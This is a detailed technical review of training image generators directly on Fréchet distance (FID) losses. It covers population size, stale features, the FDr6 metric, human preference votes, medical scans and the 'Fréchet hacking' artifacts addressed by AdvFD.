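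They also avoid computing a matrix square root at every step. Like FastFID, they get the trace from eigenvalues, but they use the full-sized matrix Σr^½ΣgΣr^½ because FastFID's matrix is smaller only when there are fewer images than features. They compute Σr^½ once, in advance. The product is symmetric, so they can find its eigenvalues with a routine for symmetric matrices, which is much faster than the general one. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj estimated that full-sized matrices would add 13 days per million training steps. At that rate, a run of 62,500 steps would take less than a day longer.

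Finally, they divide the distance by its own current value:

loss = FD / (FD + 0.01), with the denominator treated as a constant

The loss is therefore always close to 1, but its gradient is not zero, because only the numerator passes gradients. This gradient equals that of log(FD + 0.01). *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models* (2026), which uses the same scaling, notes that it leaves the direction of each distance's gradient unchanged. With Inception alone, the scaling probably matters little, since AdamW largely removes the scale. It matters when the loss sums distances from several feature networks. Real validation photographs score 56.87 in the features of ConvNeXt-v2, a convolutional network, and 0.04 in those of MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. Without scaling, the larger distance would dominate the sum.

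### How large the population has to be

Yang and colleagues tested different population sizes on pMF-B, a generator with 118 million weights that produces 256×256 ImageNet images directly as pixels in one network evaluation. Its FID was 3.31. They trained it for 50 epochs on the Inception distance alone, which is about 62,500 steps if an epoch is as many images as ImageNet's training set contains.

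The two middle columns of the table are calculated from their settings. For moving averages, the population is the number of equally weighted images that would give an equally precise average.

| Source of the statistics | Population | Average age of the features, in steps | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | – | – | 3.31 |
| Current batch only | 1,024 | 0 | 3.84 |
| Queue of 5,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 1.05 |
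| Queue of 10,000 | 10,000 | 4 | 0.93 |
| Queue of 50,000 | 50,000 | 24 | 0.89 |
| Queue of 100,000 | 100,000 | 48 | 0.93 |
| Queue of 500,000 | 500,000 | 244 | 1.22 |
| Moving average, β = 0.9 | 19,000 | 9 | 0.98 |
| Moving average, β = 0.99 | 204,000 | 99 | 0.84 |
| Moving average, β = 0.999 | 2 million | 999 | 0.81 |
| Moving average, β = 0.9999 | 20 million | 9,999 | 0.98 |

Most of the gain comes between 1,024 and 5,000 images. In that range the population first exceeds Inception's 2,048 features, so the covariance can have some spread in every direction. In the idealised case of independent features with equal variance, the generator with the lowest batch score has at most 0.71 of the correct spread at 1,024 images and about 0.95 at 5,000.

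The idealised case exaggerates the damage. A generator with 0.71 of the correct spread in every feature would have an FID of about 170, but the real generator's FID rose only to 3.84. Real Inception features have most of their variance in far fewer directions than the idealised case assumes, and the learning rate of one in a million may also have kept the generator from changing much.

Once the population is large enough, the exact setting matters much less. Queues of 5,000 to 100,000 and β values of 0.9 to 0.9999 all brought FID to about 1. Each score comes from a single run, so the ordering of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.89 is less certain than the gap between these scores and 3.84. The researchers also chose β = 0.999 using the same score they reported.

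### Why old features mislead the generator

The queue of 500,000 did worse than the queue of 50,000, although more samples give a more precise estimate of the mean and covariance. Yang and colleagues attribute this to stale features. The generator changes at every step, so a long queue contains features from many of its past versions.

Suppose the real feature follows N(0, 1). The generator used to produce N(1, 1) and now produces N(0, 1), but 90% of the features in the queue came from the old version. The queue's mean is 0.9, and its variance is 1.09 because mixing the two versions adds spread that neither has. A new image at z = 0, the mean of the correct distribution, gets a target of −0.86. The loss therefore keeps pushing the generator after it is already correct, and the generator overshoots.

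Age can't be the whole explanation. With β = 0.999 the average feature is about 1,000 steps old, four times as old as in the queue of 500,000, yet the FID was 0.81, against 1.22 for the queue. Features left over from the warm start can't explain it either, because the queue replaces all its contents in about 490 steps, less than 1% of the training.

One possible reason, inferred here and not tested by the researchers, is that the two kinds of record discard old batches differently. A queue counts its oldest batch as much as its newest and then drops it all at once, while a moving average always gives the newest batch the most weight. Suppose that at each step the generator's mean moves by a small fraction k of the error in the recorded mean. With a moving average, the generator may swing past the target and back, but algebra shows that the swings always die out. With a queue covering T steps,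 they die out only if k × T is below about 4.9, and above that each swing is larger than the one before. Training curves from the run with 500,000 would show whether anything like this happened.

Feng and colleagues object to using any record of past images, because it biases the gradient towards what the generator used to produce. Instead, they draw a large fresh batch at every step and use gradient caching to compute its exact gradient in small chunks that fit into memory. A larger batch means fewer updates in the same computing time. In their test the best size was above 2,048, and they used 5,120 for ImageNet. However, their loss was a kernel distance, which does not need a 2,048×2,048 covariance matrix. With the Fréchet distance, a fresh batch of 5,120 would give about the same small-sample error as the shortest queue in the table.

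### Why 128 images helped GANs in 2020 and 1,024 images hurt pMF-B

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj concluded that 128 images were enough for training on FID, but Yang and colleagues found that 1,024 were not. Batch size cannot explain the disagreement, because the small-sample error is much larger at 128. At least three other differences between the studies could explain it, but no experiment has separated their effects, so what follows is inference.

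The 2020 GANs started much further from the target than pMF-B. Their FIDs were between 15.67 and 129.48 without the new loss, while pMF-B started at 3.31. With one feature and batches of 10, the batch score is lowest when the generator has 0.88 of the correct spread, so training moves the generator there. A generator that starts with twice the correct spread improves its true score from 1 to 0.014, but one that starts at 0.95 of the correct spread worsens from 0.0025 to 0.014. The GANs resemble the first generator, and pMF-B resembles the second.

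The GANs also kept their discriminators. A discriminator can learn that generated images are too alike and penalise the generator for it, which would counteract the batch score's pull towards uniform output. In the GANs, the FID term was only as large as the discriminator's loss, while for pMF-B the batch score was the entire loss. The artifacts SNGAN produced without a discriminator are weak evidence for this explanation.

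The two papers also made different comparisons. The 2020 paper tested whether a GAN trained from scratch does better with FID in its loss than without it, while the 2026 paper tested whether training on FID makes a finished generator better or worse. A loss with a slightly wrong optimum can easily speed up early training and still do harm at the end.

Yang and colleagues describe small-batch estimates as unstable and noisy. Noise is probably the lesser problem, since it averages out over thousands of steps. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) later used FD-loss with gradient batches of 256, and *Depth as Time in One-Step Generative Models* (2026) used it with only 32, fewer than the GANs had in 2020. Both kept moving averages of the statistics with β = 0.999, which gives an effective sample of about 64,000 images even at 32 images per step.

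An experiment that takes little compute could separate the effect of the starting point from that of the discriminator. Yang and colleagues trained one generator that started at an FID of 291.59 and had no discriminator. If training it with batches of 1,024 and no record improved it, a distant starting point would be enough for improvement without a discriminator.

### An FID of 0.72 in one step

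For their main results, Yang and colleagues trained nine generators from three families for 100 epochs each. The pMF models work on pixels and the iMF models on a compressed version of the image, and both use one network evaluation per image. The JiT models are diffusion-type generators that normally take 50 steps, or 200 evaluations, per image. After training, all nine generated an image in a single evaluation.

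| Generator | Weights (millions) | Evaluations before | FID before | FID after, in one evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pMF-B | 118 | 1 | 3.31 | 0.77 |
| pMF-L | 410 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.73 |
| pMF-H | 935 | 1 | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| iMF-B | 89 | 1 | 3.45 | 0.79 |
| iMF-L | 409 | 1 | 1.93 | 0.75 |
| iMF-XL | 610 | 1 | 1.82 | 0.72 |
| JiT-B | 131 | 200 | 3.71 | 0.76 |
| JiT-L | 459 | 200 | 2.59 | 0.73 |
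| JiT-H | 953 | 200 | 1.97 | 0.72 |

The generators differ tenfold in size and twofold in starting FID, but all end between 0.72 and 0.79, as the last column shows. Part of the reason may be that FID from 50,000 images cannot go much lower. Chen's comparisons of real CIFAR photographs with each other imply that a perfect generator would still score about 0.5 with 50,000 images, from sampling error alone. ImageNet is more varied, so a perfect generator would probably score higher there. If so, most of the remaining 0.72 is sampling error, and the loss has almost no differences left to correct. Extrapolating the scores to an infinite sample, as Chong and Forsyth proposed, would test this.

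Turning JiT into a one-step generator was harder. JiT learned to predict the clean image from a noisy one, so one can feed it pure noise and take its first prediction as the final image. But a network trained this way tends to predict the average of all the images the noise could turn into, and from pure noise that average is a blur. JiT-L got an FID of 291.59 when used this way. After 50 epochs of training with FD-loss, it got 0.77 in one step, lower than the 2.59 the original model gets in 50 steps.

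Researchers usually convert a multi-step generator into a one-step generator by distillation, which trains the new version to reproduce the original's outputs, or by training against a discriminator. FD-loss uses neither method. Its only targets are the mean and covariance of the whole image set, so it does not specify which picture a given noise input should become. These targets were enough to turn blurs into recognisable pictures, which is the best evidence so far that FID can guide a generator that starts far from realistic output. It probably helped that JiT had already learned what the pictures look like at lower noise levels. The pictures still had flaws, and Yang and colleagues suspect that Inception alone is too weak for this task and may leave artifacts.

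Others have since applied the scheme to different parts and types of generators. *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment* freezes the generator and trains only the decoder, the network that turns a compressed image into pixels. *Beyond Token-Level Cross-Entropy* (2026) extends FD-loss to autoregressive generators, which build an image piece by piece, and reports substantially lower FIDs.

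### A trial with text prompts

Yang and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model with 2.5 billion weights, to generate an image in one network evaluation instead of 56. They ran 15,000 steps at 256×256 pixels, combining the distances in three feature spaces. One version used reference statistics from 3 million captioned web photographs, and the other used statistics from 60,000 stylised pictures made by GPT-4o. Samples from both still show recognisable content from the prompts, but the first version's look like photographs and the second's like illustrations, so the reference statistics also set the style. The paper gives no scores for this trial, so the trial shows only that the method can run at this scale.

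The loss compares a set of generated pictures with a set of reference pictures and ignores captions, or class labels in the case of ImageNet. A picture of a boat therefore counts the same whether the prompt asked for a boat or a garden, and any match between picture and prompt has to be retained from the original training. Feng and colleagues tested how much this matters when they converted the four-step model FLUX.2 [klein] to one step with their kernel distance. They scored it on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the objects, numbers and colours in a picture match the prompt. Matching pictures alone raised the one-step version's score from 0.474 before training to 0.801, and matching pictures together with their captions raised it only slightly further, to 0.826.

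### What the shared reference statistics do to comparisons

The reported FID and the FD-loss use the same Inception network, the same formula, and the same mean and covariance from the ImageNet training photographs. They differ only in the sample, because the reported FID is computed on 50,000 new images. The reported FID of 0.72 is therefore close to being a training loss measured on fresh samples.

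Yang and colleagues scored their ImageNet generators against the training photographs, which is standard practice. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj reported a score against validation images, but that would be as weak a safeguard here as it was for their GANs.

The bigger difficulty is comparing these models with others. Apart from the models trained with FD-loss, the lowest FID that Yang and colleagues measured was 1.01, for BAR-L, which uses 2,048 evaluations per image. pMF-H has a lower FID with one evaluation, but it was trained to reduce FID and BAR-L was not, so the gap is not evidence that pMF-H makes better pictures. Yang and colleagues say that their generator with an FID of 0.81 does not necessarily look better than others with FIDs of 1.0 to 1.5.

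Other laboratories optimise FID too, though less directly. They tune the guidance strength to lower it and use it to choose between versions of a model. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach* (Xu and Wang, 2026) reports the version with the lowest FID during the last stage of training. Selecting among a few dozen versions optimises the score much less than 125,000 gradient steps do.

Part of the gap between their 1.11 and the 0.72 may also come from how the class labels were chosen rather than from the generators. They drew labels at random, while Yang and colleagues made exactly 50 images per class, which can lower FID by up to 10%. That would bring 1.11 down to about 1.0 at best.

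In 2020, Mathiasen and Hvilshøj asked researchers to mark every model trained on FID. The tables in the 2026 paper do so, while Xu and Wang end their paper's full title with "without Fréchet losses". They trained their three-step generator against a discriminator that takes features from a diffusion-type network. Their training did not use Inception, so the generator's FID of 1.11 reflects how well the training carried over to a different network. pMF-H was trained on FID, so its score of 0.72 cannot show this, and its results have to be checked in other feature spaces.

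## Whether images improved as FID fell below the real-image score

ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 against the training photographs, and the best generators trained on FID reach a better score, 0.72. Yang and colleagues point out that people can still clearly tell generated images from photographs, so below some point a lower FID must reflect something other than greater realism.

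### How generated images can score better than photographs

Sampling error should raise the scores of the validation set and the generated sets by similar amounts, because each contains 50,000 images. pMF-H scores only 0.72 in total, so sampling error probably accounts for less than half of the validation set's 1.68. The rest would be a real difference between the validation and training photographs. A generator trained on the statistics of the training photographs can reproduce features that the validation photographs lack.

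A score below 1.68 therefore means that a generator's images match the Inception mean and covariance of one collection of real photographs more closely than a second collection does. The loss trains the generator to do this, but a lower score is no evidence of realism, since the photographs that score worse are real.

Generators that never trained on FID, such as BAR-L and the diffusion model RAE-XL, have also scored below 1.68, so training on FID widened an existing gap.

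### FDr and FDr6

To see how a generator does outside Inception's feature space, Yang and colleagues compute its Fréchet distance with other networks and divide each distance by the one that real validation photographs get with the same network:

FDr(G) = FD(G, T) / FD(V, T)

Here G is the set of generated images, T the training photographs and V the validation photographs, which score 1 by definition. FDr6 is the average of this ratio over six networks: Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP2. SigLIP2, like CLIP, was trained to match pictures with captions. Erbach and colleagues adapted their FDr-5 from FDr6.

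The one-step generator pMF-B scores much worse relative to real photographs in CLIP features than in Inception features. Its Inception distance is 3.31 and the photographs' is 1.68, a ratio of about 2. In CLIP features, the distances are 130.6 and 5.60, a ratio of about 23.

Yang and colleagues claim too much when they describe a ratio of 2 as "perceptually twice as far" from the training set as real photographs are. The Fréchet formula gives a squared distance, so a ratio of 2 corresponds to about 1.4 times the distance, and nobody has shown that distances in these feature spaces are proportional to the differences people see.

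The average also gives the six networks unequal influence. For pMF-B, SigLIP2 and CLIP together contribute 66% of FDr6, while Inception contributes 2%. If the Inception ratio fell to zero, FDr6 would drop only from 13.70 to 13.37. FDr6 is therefore almost a held-out score for a generator trained on Inception alone, but not for one trained on SigLIP2. Yang and colleagues warn that the value depends on the choice of networks, and that every ratio still relies on a mean and a covariance.

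Other laboratories have begun to use FDr6. *FeaTok* (Zhang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main measure and recomputes it for many published generators. It reports 4.11 for BAR-L, while Yang and colleagues got 3.57, perhaps because the sampling settings differed. Small differences in FDr6 between papers therefore mean little, but large ones are more informative. The autoregressive generator RAR-XXL has an Inception ratio of 0.88, better than real photographs, but an FDr6 of 15.07 and a CLIP ratio of 40. Its FID of about 1.5 is less than half that of pMF-B, yet its FDr6 is worse.

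### Training pMF-B in one feature space and testing it in the others

Yang and colleagues trained copies of pMF-B for 50 epochs on the Fréchet distance in different feature spaces, then scored every copy in all six spaces. The middle columns of the table give the ratio FDr, which for Inception is the FID divided by 1.68.

| Network used in the loss | FID | ConvNeXt-v2 | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP | FDr6 |
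| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 3.31 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1.64 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
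| SigLIP2 and Inception | 0.89 | 0.95 | 4.99 | 8.66 | 6.83 | 13.75 | 5.95 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Training on Inception cut FID by 76%, FDr6 by 21% and the CLIP ratio by 10%, so most, but not all, of the drop in FID was specific to Inception. The ratio fell in all five held-out feature spaces, by between 10% and 38%, and these five account for more than nine-tenths of the drop in FDr6. Yang and colleagues also judged the images visibly better. Changing the generator's weights thus improved the images more generally than choosing among finished face images, which had hardly lowered the CLIP distance.

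Training on SigLIP2 had the opposite effect on FID, which rose from 3.31 to 7.71 while FDr6 fell from 13.70 to 5.85. Part of that fall came from the SigLIP2 ratio, which the loss targeted. But the CLIP ratio, which no loss in the table used, fell by 53%, and the DINOv2 ratio fell by 58%. CLIP and SigLIP2 were both trained on captioned pictures, so some agreement between them is expected. DINOv2 was trained on pictures without captions, so the fall in its ratio is stronger evidence that the images improved.

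The effect on the scores depended on the type of network used in training. Inception and ConvNeXt-v2 are convolutional networks, and the other four are vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. Training on any one transformer improved the ratios in all four transformer spaces but worsened FID. Training on either convolutional network improved every score, though the gains in the transformer spaces were smaller.

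Yang and colleagues take the rising FIDs as a sign that Inception cannot detect some improvements. They report that images from generators trained on transformer features have better object structure than those with the lowest FID. The FIDs may also have risen because the images are too typical of their classes and too similar to one another, as happens with strong guidance towards the class label. The SigLIP2-trained generator has an Inception Score of 399, compared with 232 for real photographs. Since every set has 50 images per class, a score that high means that Inception classifies these images much more confidently than photographs. Measuring the variety of this generator's output would show which explanation is better.

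The conflict matters less in practice because one generator can do well in both kinds of space. Adding Inception and MAE to the SigLIP2 loss brought FID back to 0.94 and gave the lowest CLIP ratio in the table, 9.81. In the longer runs on pMF-H, training on Inception alone gave an FID of 0.72 and an FDr6 of 4.86, while training on all three networks gave an FID of 0.77 and an FDr6 of 1.89.

The three-network pMF-H's FDr6 of 1.89 is the average of widely differing ratios. They are 0.35 for MAE, 0.46 for Inception and 0.57 for ConvNeXt-v2, but 1.74 for DINOv2, 2.46 for SigLIP2 and 5.77 for CLIP. Ratios below 1 lower the average, although generated images cannot be more realistic than photographs. Counting those ratios as 1 would raise FDr6 to 2.16.

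Feng and colleagues tested the same generator with the sliced Wasserstein distance in 14 feature spaces, again scaled so that real photographs score 1. It averaged 2.05, scoring below 1 for Inception, ConvNeXt-v2 and MAE but 4.76 for PE-Core, another network trained on captioned pictures. The gap to real photographs is therefore not an artifact of the Fréchet formula or of the six networks Yang and colleagues chose.

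### When FID improved and the other scores got worse

Training on Inception did not always improve scores on other networks. With the queue of 500,000 stale images, pMF-B's FID improved to 1.22, but its FDr6 rose from 13.70 to 17.67. The ratio rose for four of the five held-out networks, including CLIP, where it went from 23.30 to 33.92. This is the paper's clearest example because the generator used one network evaluation per image before and after. *AdvFD* introduces the term "Fréchet hacking" for this kind of over-optimisation.

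The three JiT generators also got worse in FDr6 after training on Inception alone.

| Generator | FID, original | FDr6, original | FID, Inception loss | FDr6, Inception loss | FID, three-network loss | FDr6, three-network loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JiT-B | 3.71 | 15.65 | 0.76 | 22.48 | 1.00 | 5.53 |
| JiT-L | 2.59 | 10.73 | 0.73 | 12.75 | 0.77 | 3.24 |
| JiT-H | 1.97 | 7.66 | 0.72 | 10.18 | 0.75 | 2.65 |

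The table does not show that training on Inception damaged the generators, because the originals use 200 network evaluations per image and the trained versions use one. With a single evaluation, JiT-L had an FDr6 of 214.75 before training and 12.86 after 50 epochs on Inception. Training greatly improved the one-step images, but they were still, on average, further from photographs than the images the original makes with 200 evaluations.

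The table is still evidence against using FID to compare the two versions. One-step JiT-B has an FID of 0.76, which is far better than the original's 3.71 and also better than the score for real photographs, but its FDr6 is much worse than the original's. Nearly all of JiT-H's deterioration came from two networks. Its MAE ratio rose from 5.65 to 13.21 and its SigLIP2 ratio from 11.91 to 20.70, while its CLIP ratio fell slightly.

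Replacing Inception with a single newer network did not remove the problem. When Yang and colleagues trained one-step JiT-L on SigLIP2 alone, its MAE ratio was 27.68, compared with 8.07 for the original, and its FDr6 was 9.04. Adding MAE to the loss reduced the MAE ratio to 0.96 and FDr6 to 3.83. The typewriters with implausible keys in Feng and colleagues' experiment showed a similar weakness in DINOv2.

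### Pushing Inception's scores on purpose

Yang and colleagues also tested how far training could improve the Inception-based scores. The Inception Score is differentiable too, and they optimised it with a record of past images, as they had done for FID. As a stress test, they trained pMF-B with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, 100 times their usual setting for this generator.

The Inception Score reached 660, compared with 232 for real validation photographs and a maximum of about 1,000, the number of classes. FID was 2.09, which is better than pMF-B's score before training and about the same as the 2.12 that SiT-XL/2 gets with guidance. But the images had obvious artifacts and unnatural colours, and FDr6 rose to 50.66, compared with 8.44 for SiT-XL/2.

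The test changed both the objective and the learning rate, so it does not show which change ruined the images. Its settings were also chosen to break the scores rather than to produce a useful generator. But Yang and colleagues report that early in the project they repeatedly got similar generators without trying to, with FIDs between 0.9 and 2.1, Inception Scores between 500 and 900, and poor images. These results led them to develop FDr6.

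### What people preferred

Scores from pretrained networks can disagree, so Yang and colleagues had people judge the images. They showed each voter two anonymous 3×3 grids of images from the same ImageNet class, in random left-right order, and asked which had the higher visual fidelity. Voters could declare a tie, which counted as half a vote for each side. Seventeen people cast 2,929 valid votes.

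The votes covered two kinds of comparison:

1. Three generators, one from each family, each against its own version before training, with the same starting noise.
2. Three generators against real validation photographs.

Voters preferred the trained version in all three families. The trained pMF-H did best of the generators against photographs, but voters still chose the photographs more often. Its FID is 0.77, less than half that of the photographs, so the voters' preference contradicts the FID ranking.

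If the votes were spread evenly over the six pairs, each pair got about 490, enough to estimate a preference rate to within about five percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because only 17 people voted, and each person's votes are likely to be similar. The question also covered only fidelity, so a generator that made excellent but nearly identical images could have won.

Every trained generator shown to voters had used the three-network loss rather than Inception alone, so the study gives no direct evidence on whether lowering FID by itself makes images look better to people. It also does not test the claim that the generator with the lowest FID does not look best, which rests on the researchers' own inspection of sample images and on scores from other networks. A vote between the two versions of pMF-H, with FIDs of 0.72 and 0.77 and FDr6 values of 4.86 and 1.89, would test that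 claim and could run on the same voting page.

Feng and colleagues used PickScore, a network trained on people's choices between images, instead of human voters. Starting from the three-network pMF-H, they trained their own generator, iRDM, on a kernel distance in ten feature spaces, then compared 4,000 pairs of images that the two generators made from the same noise. The iRDM image got the higher PickScore in 71.2% of pairs. Meanwhile, the generator's images moved away from the training photographs in Inception's features, where its sliced Wasserstein ratio rose from 0.67, better than real photographs, to 1.27, worse than them.

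The same test also gives a reason not to trust PickScore too far. It gave the iRDM images higher scores than held-out photographs in 63.6% of classes. ImageNet photographs are often badly lit or cluttered, so people might find the generated images more attractive, but PickScore would then be measuring attractiveness rather than realism. FID became suspect because it, too, ranked generated images above photographs.

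### Earlier comparisons of FID with human judgment

Before anyone trained a generator on FID at scale, researchers had found that it could disagree with human judgments. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) reported that Fréchet distances in stronger feature spaces, such as DINOv2's, agree better with human judgments than FID does. They also argued that existing metrics treat diffusion models unfairly. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, also found that FID contradicted human raters. They attributed this to Inception's poor representation of the varied content that text-to-image models produce, the false assumption that its features follow a Gaussian distribution, and the large samples that FID needs.

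These studies examined generators that had not been trained on FID. They explain why images with a lower FID need not look better, but they cannot show how much wider the gap between FID and visual quality becomes when a generator is trained to lower FID. The same caution applies to newer metrics that have performed well. Koo (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 with human preferences for cFreD, a Fréchet distance that takes the text prompt into account, on a benchmark of text-to-image models. Those models were not optimised for cFreD, and the correlation could fall if the metric were used as a loss.

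### Variety, quality and the reference photographs

Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, add another possible cause, the set of real photographs that FID uses for comparison. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 using 15 to 50 denoising steps. More steps generally improve each image, and scores from ImageReward, a network trained to predict human preferences, mostly confirmed this. They then computed FID against six sets of real images.

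On the two sets of faces, FID fell as ImageReward rose, as it should. On ImageNet and two collections of varied everyday photographs, COCO and Flickr30K, FID rose as the images got better. Lee and Pak attribute the difference to how tightly the real images cluster in feature space. Their measure of clustering statistically explained 71% of the variation between datasets in how FID responded to extra steps, and 83% when they replaced Inception with DINOv2, so using a better network would not remove the effect.

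Six datasets are few for such a conclusion, and most of the evidence for it comes from the two sets of faces. Among the other four, clustering does not predict well how FID behaved. COCO is slightly more tightly clustered than MJHQ-30K, a set of AI-generated images, but FID behaved worse on COCO.

Lee and Pak also measured how closely FID tracked precision and recall. Precision, the share of generated images that fall among the real ones in feature space, reflects quality. Recall, the share of real images that fall among the generated ones, reflects variety. With ImageNet as the reference, recall alone explained 95% of the variation in FID and precision explained 69%. For FFHQ, a set of face images, recall explained 67% and precision 99%.

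This helps explain what training on FID did to the ImageNet generators.

| Images | FID | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validation photographs | 1.68 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| pMF-B before training | 3.31 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| pMF-B trained on Inception | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| pMF-H before training | 2.29 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| pMF-H trained on Inception | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| JiT-B before training | 3.71 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
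| JiT-B trained on Inception | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

Before training, each generator had higher precision and lower recall than real photographs, a typical effect of guidance towards the class label. Training on FID moved both figures almost exactly to the level of the photographs. Much of the fall in FID probably came from recovering variety that guidance had removed. That is a real improvement, but voters comparing the fidelity of nine images at a time can hardly notice it. It may also reduce fidelity, because the generator now has to make unusual pictures that it rarely made before.

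### Testing the images by their usefulness

Images can also be judged by how useful they are for a task. In *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, Marshall, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked with diffusion models that generate liver CT and brain MRI scans to match a map of where the organ and tumour should be. After ordinary training, they fine-tuned each model with FD-loss for 20,000 steps.

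They computed the Fréchet distance over a queue of 5,000 scans. At every step they backpropagated through 16 new scans and all 25 denoising steps that produced each one. They also generated 32 more scans without gradients to refresh the queue faster.

They then trained a second network on real scans and the generated ones to outline tumours, and tested it on real scans from other patients. The table gives its Dice score for tumour regions, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines and is 100 when they match exactly.

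| Training data | Liver, LiTS | Liver, MCT-LTDiag | Brain, enhancing tumour | Brain, dead tissue in the tumour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real scans, rotated and distorted for variety | 44.9 | 60.8 | 68.2 | 47.6 |
| With generated scans, no Fréchet loss | 46.9 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Fréchet loss on Inception | 44.5 | 55.8 | 65.3 | 42.9 |
| Fréchet loss on RadInceptionV3 | 47.2 | 52.4 | 63.3 | 38.8 |
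| Fréchet loss on BiomedCLIP | 47.7 | 62.9 | 66.9 | 47.4 |
| Fréchet loss on a medical DINO network | 52.3 | 64.5 | 65.5 | 46.0 |

Fine-tuning with Inception in the loss made the generated scans less useful in three of the four columns, apparently because matching the features of a network trained on everyday photographs moved the scans away from what matters for finding tumours. The best medical network raised the score by 5.4 points on one set of liver scans and 3.6 on the other.

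Rotating and distorting the real brain scans gave Dice scores at least as high as any generated data did, although the best generated scans led to more accurate tumour boundaries. Marshall and colleagues took their headline results from whichever network did best on the test scans, which probably makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are. They measured how useful the generated scans were for training, but report no radiologists' ratings of how realistic the scans look.

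RadInceptionV3 has the same design as Inception but was trained on 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images. Using it for the Fréchet loss gave worse results than using no Fréchet loss in three columns, and worse results than Inception on the MCT-LTDiag scans. Training on medical images was therefore not enough to make a network suitable for the loss. The two networks that did best, BiomedCLIP and MedDINOv3, are both vision transformers, the type that improved FDr6 most for pMF-B. But they were also trained on larger and different collections of images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the design.

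## Artifacts from continued training, and proposed remedies

The one-step JiT generators trained on Inception alone had a worse FDr6 than the originals, but that could be because the originals used 200 network evaluations per image. Gao, Zhou and colleagues tracked a generator that used one evaluation per image throughout. In *AdvFD* they describe a failure they call Fréchet hacking, in which the score in the loss keeps improving while the images or their scores in other feature spaces stop improving or get worse. Their remedy brings back a network that learns along with the generator, as a GAN's discriminator does.

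### One noise pattern for every image

Gao and colleagues first showed the problem without training a generator. They froze pMF-B, whose FID is 3.31, and learned a single pattern of pixel changes to add to all of its images, optimizing only for lower FID. The pattern cut FID by 23%, to 2.56, but added clearly visible high-frequency noise.

A noise pattern shared by all images has much less freedom than the usual attacks on FID, which fit a separate change to each image. If the pattern shifted every image's features by the same amount, it could reduce only the mean term of FID. But Inception responds somewhat differently to the same noise in different images, so the covariance probably changed a little too.

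A generator could easily learn such a pattern. pMF-B builds its images from 16×16-pixel patches, so changing the constants in its last layer could add the same noise to every patch. Training on Inception lowered pMF-B's FID by 2.50, and the noise pattern alone achieved 30% of that reduction while making the images worse. The trained generator may not have used such a pattern, since Yang and colleagues judged its images better than before. Gao and colleagues did not score the noisy images in other feature spaces or report how large the changes were.

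### Inception and CLIP scores that moved apart

In the second demonstration, Gao and colleagues trained JiT-B as a one-step generator on the Inception distance alone. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, around the middle of their full 125,000-step runs, its Inception ratio fell by 29.4% and its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%.

The generator used one evaluation per image at both points, so the number of evaluations cannot explain the rise. The proposed explanation is that each fixed network is sensitive to only some properties of an image, and the loss barely penalises errors in the rest. Once the generator has corrected the errors that Inception is most sensitive to, further improvements in FID can come from details that matter little to other networks.

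The evidence covers one generator, one held-out feature space and 25,000 steps. It does not apply to every generator, because pMF-B's CLIP ratio was 10% lower after 62,500 steps of training on Inception than at the start. JiT-B had the harder task, since its one-step images were initially blurry.

### A feature network that learns against the generator

AdvFD keeps the fixed three-network loss (SigLIP2, Inception and MAE) and adds a Fréchet distance in a fourth feature space. A second copy of Inception, whose weights can change, produces the features for this space. Training alternates between two updates:

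1. The generator makes 1,024 images, and its weights change to lower the three fixed distances and the distance in the copy's features. The copy's distance has a weight of 0.10 for JiT and 0.05 for pMF.
2. The generator stays fixed, and the copy's weights change to raise its distance between real and generated images. This update happens once for every two generator updates.

The second update makes the copy more sensitive to the remaining differences between generated images and photographs, and the next generator update reduces those differences. If a generator had learned to add a fixed noise pattern, the copy could learn to respond to it, and the pattern would then increase the loss.

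The researchers wait 1,000 steps before using the copy, phase in its weight over the next 4,000, and limit the size of each update to the copy. They use β = 0.99 instead of 0.999 for the moving averages, probably because features become outdated faster when the network changes as well as the generator. The photographs' features also change with the copy, so training needs a batch of real photographs at each step, while FD-loss needs only their stored mean and covariance.

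### Why the copy needs whitening

If the copy's only goal were a larger Fréchet distance, it could succeed without detecting any new difference between the images. Multiplying all its features by a number c multiplies the means by c and the covariances by c². The squared distance between the means then grows by a factor of c², and so does the trace term:

tr(c²Σg + c²Σr − 2(c⁴ΣgΣr)^½) = c² tr(Σg + Σr − 2(ΣgΣr)^½)

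In the earlier example, the real features follow N(0, 1), the generated features follow N(1, 4), and the distance is 2. Multiplying the features by 10 changes the distributions to N(0, 100) and N(10, 400) and the distance to (10 − 0)² + (20 − 10)² = 200, although the images have not changed.

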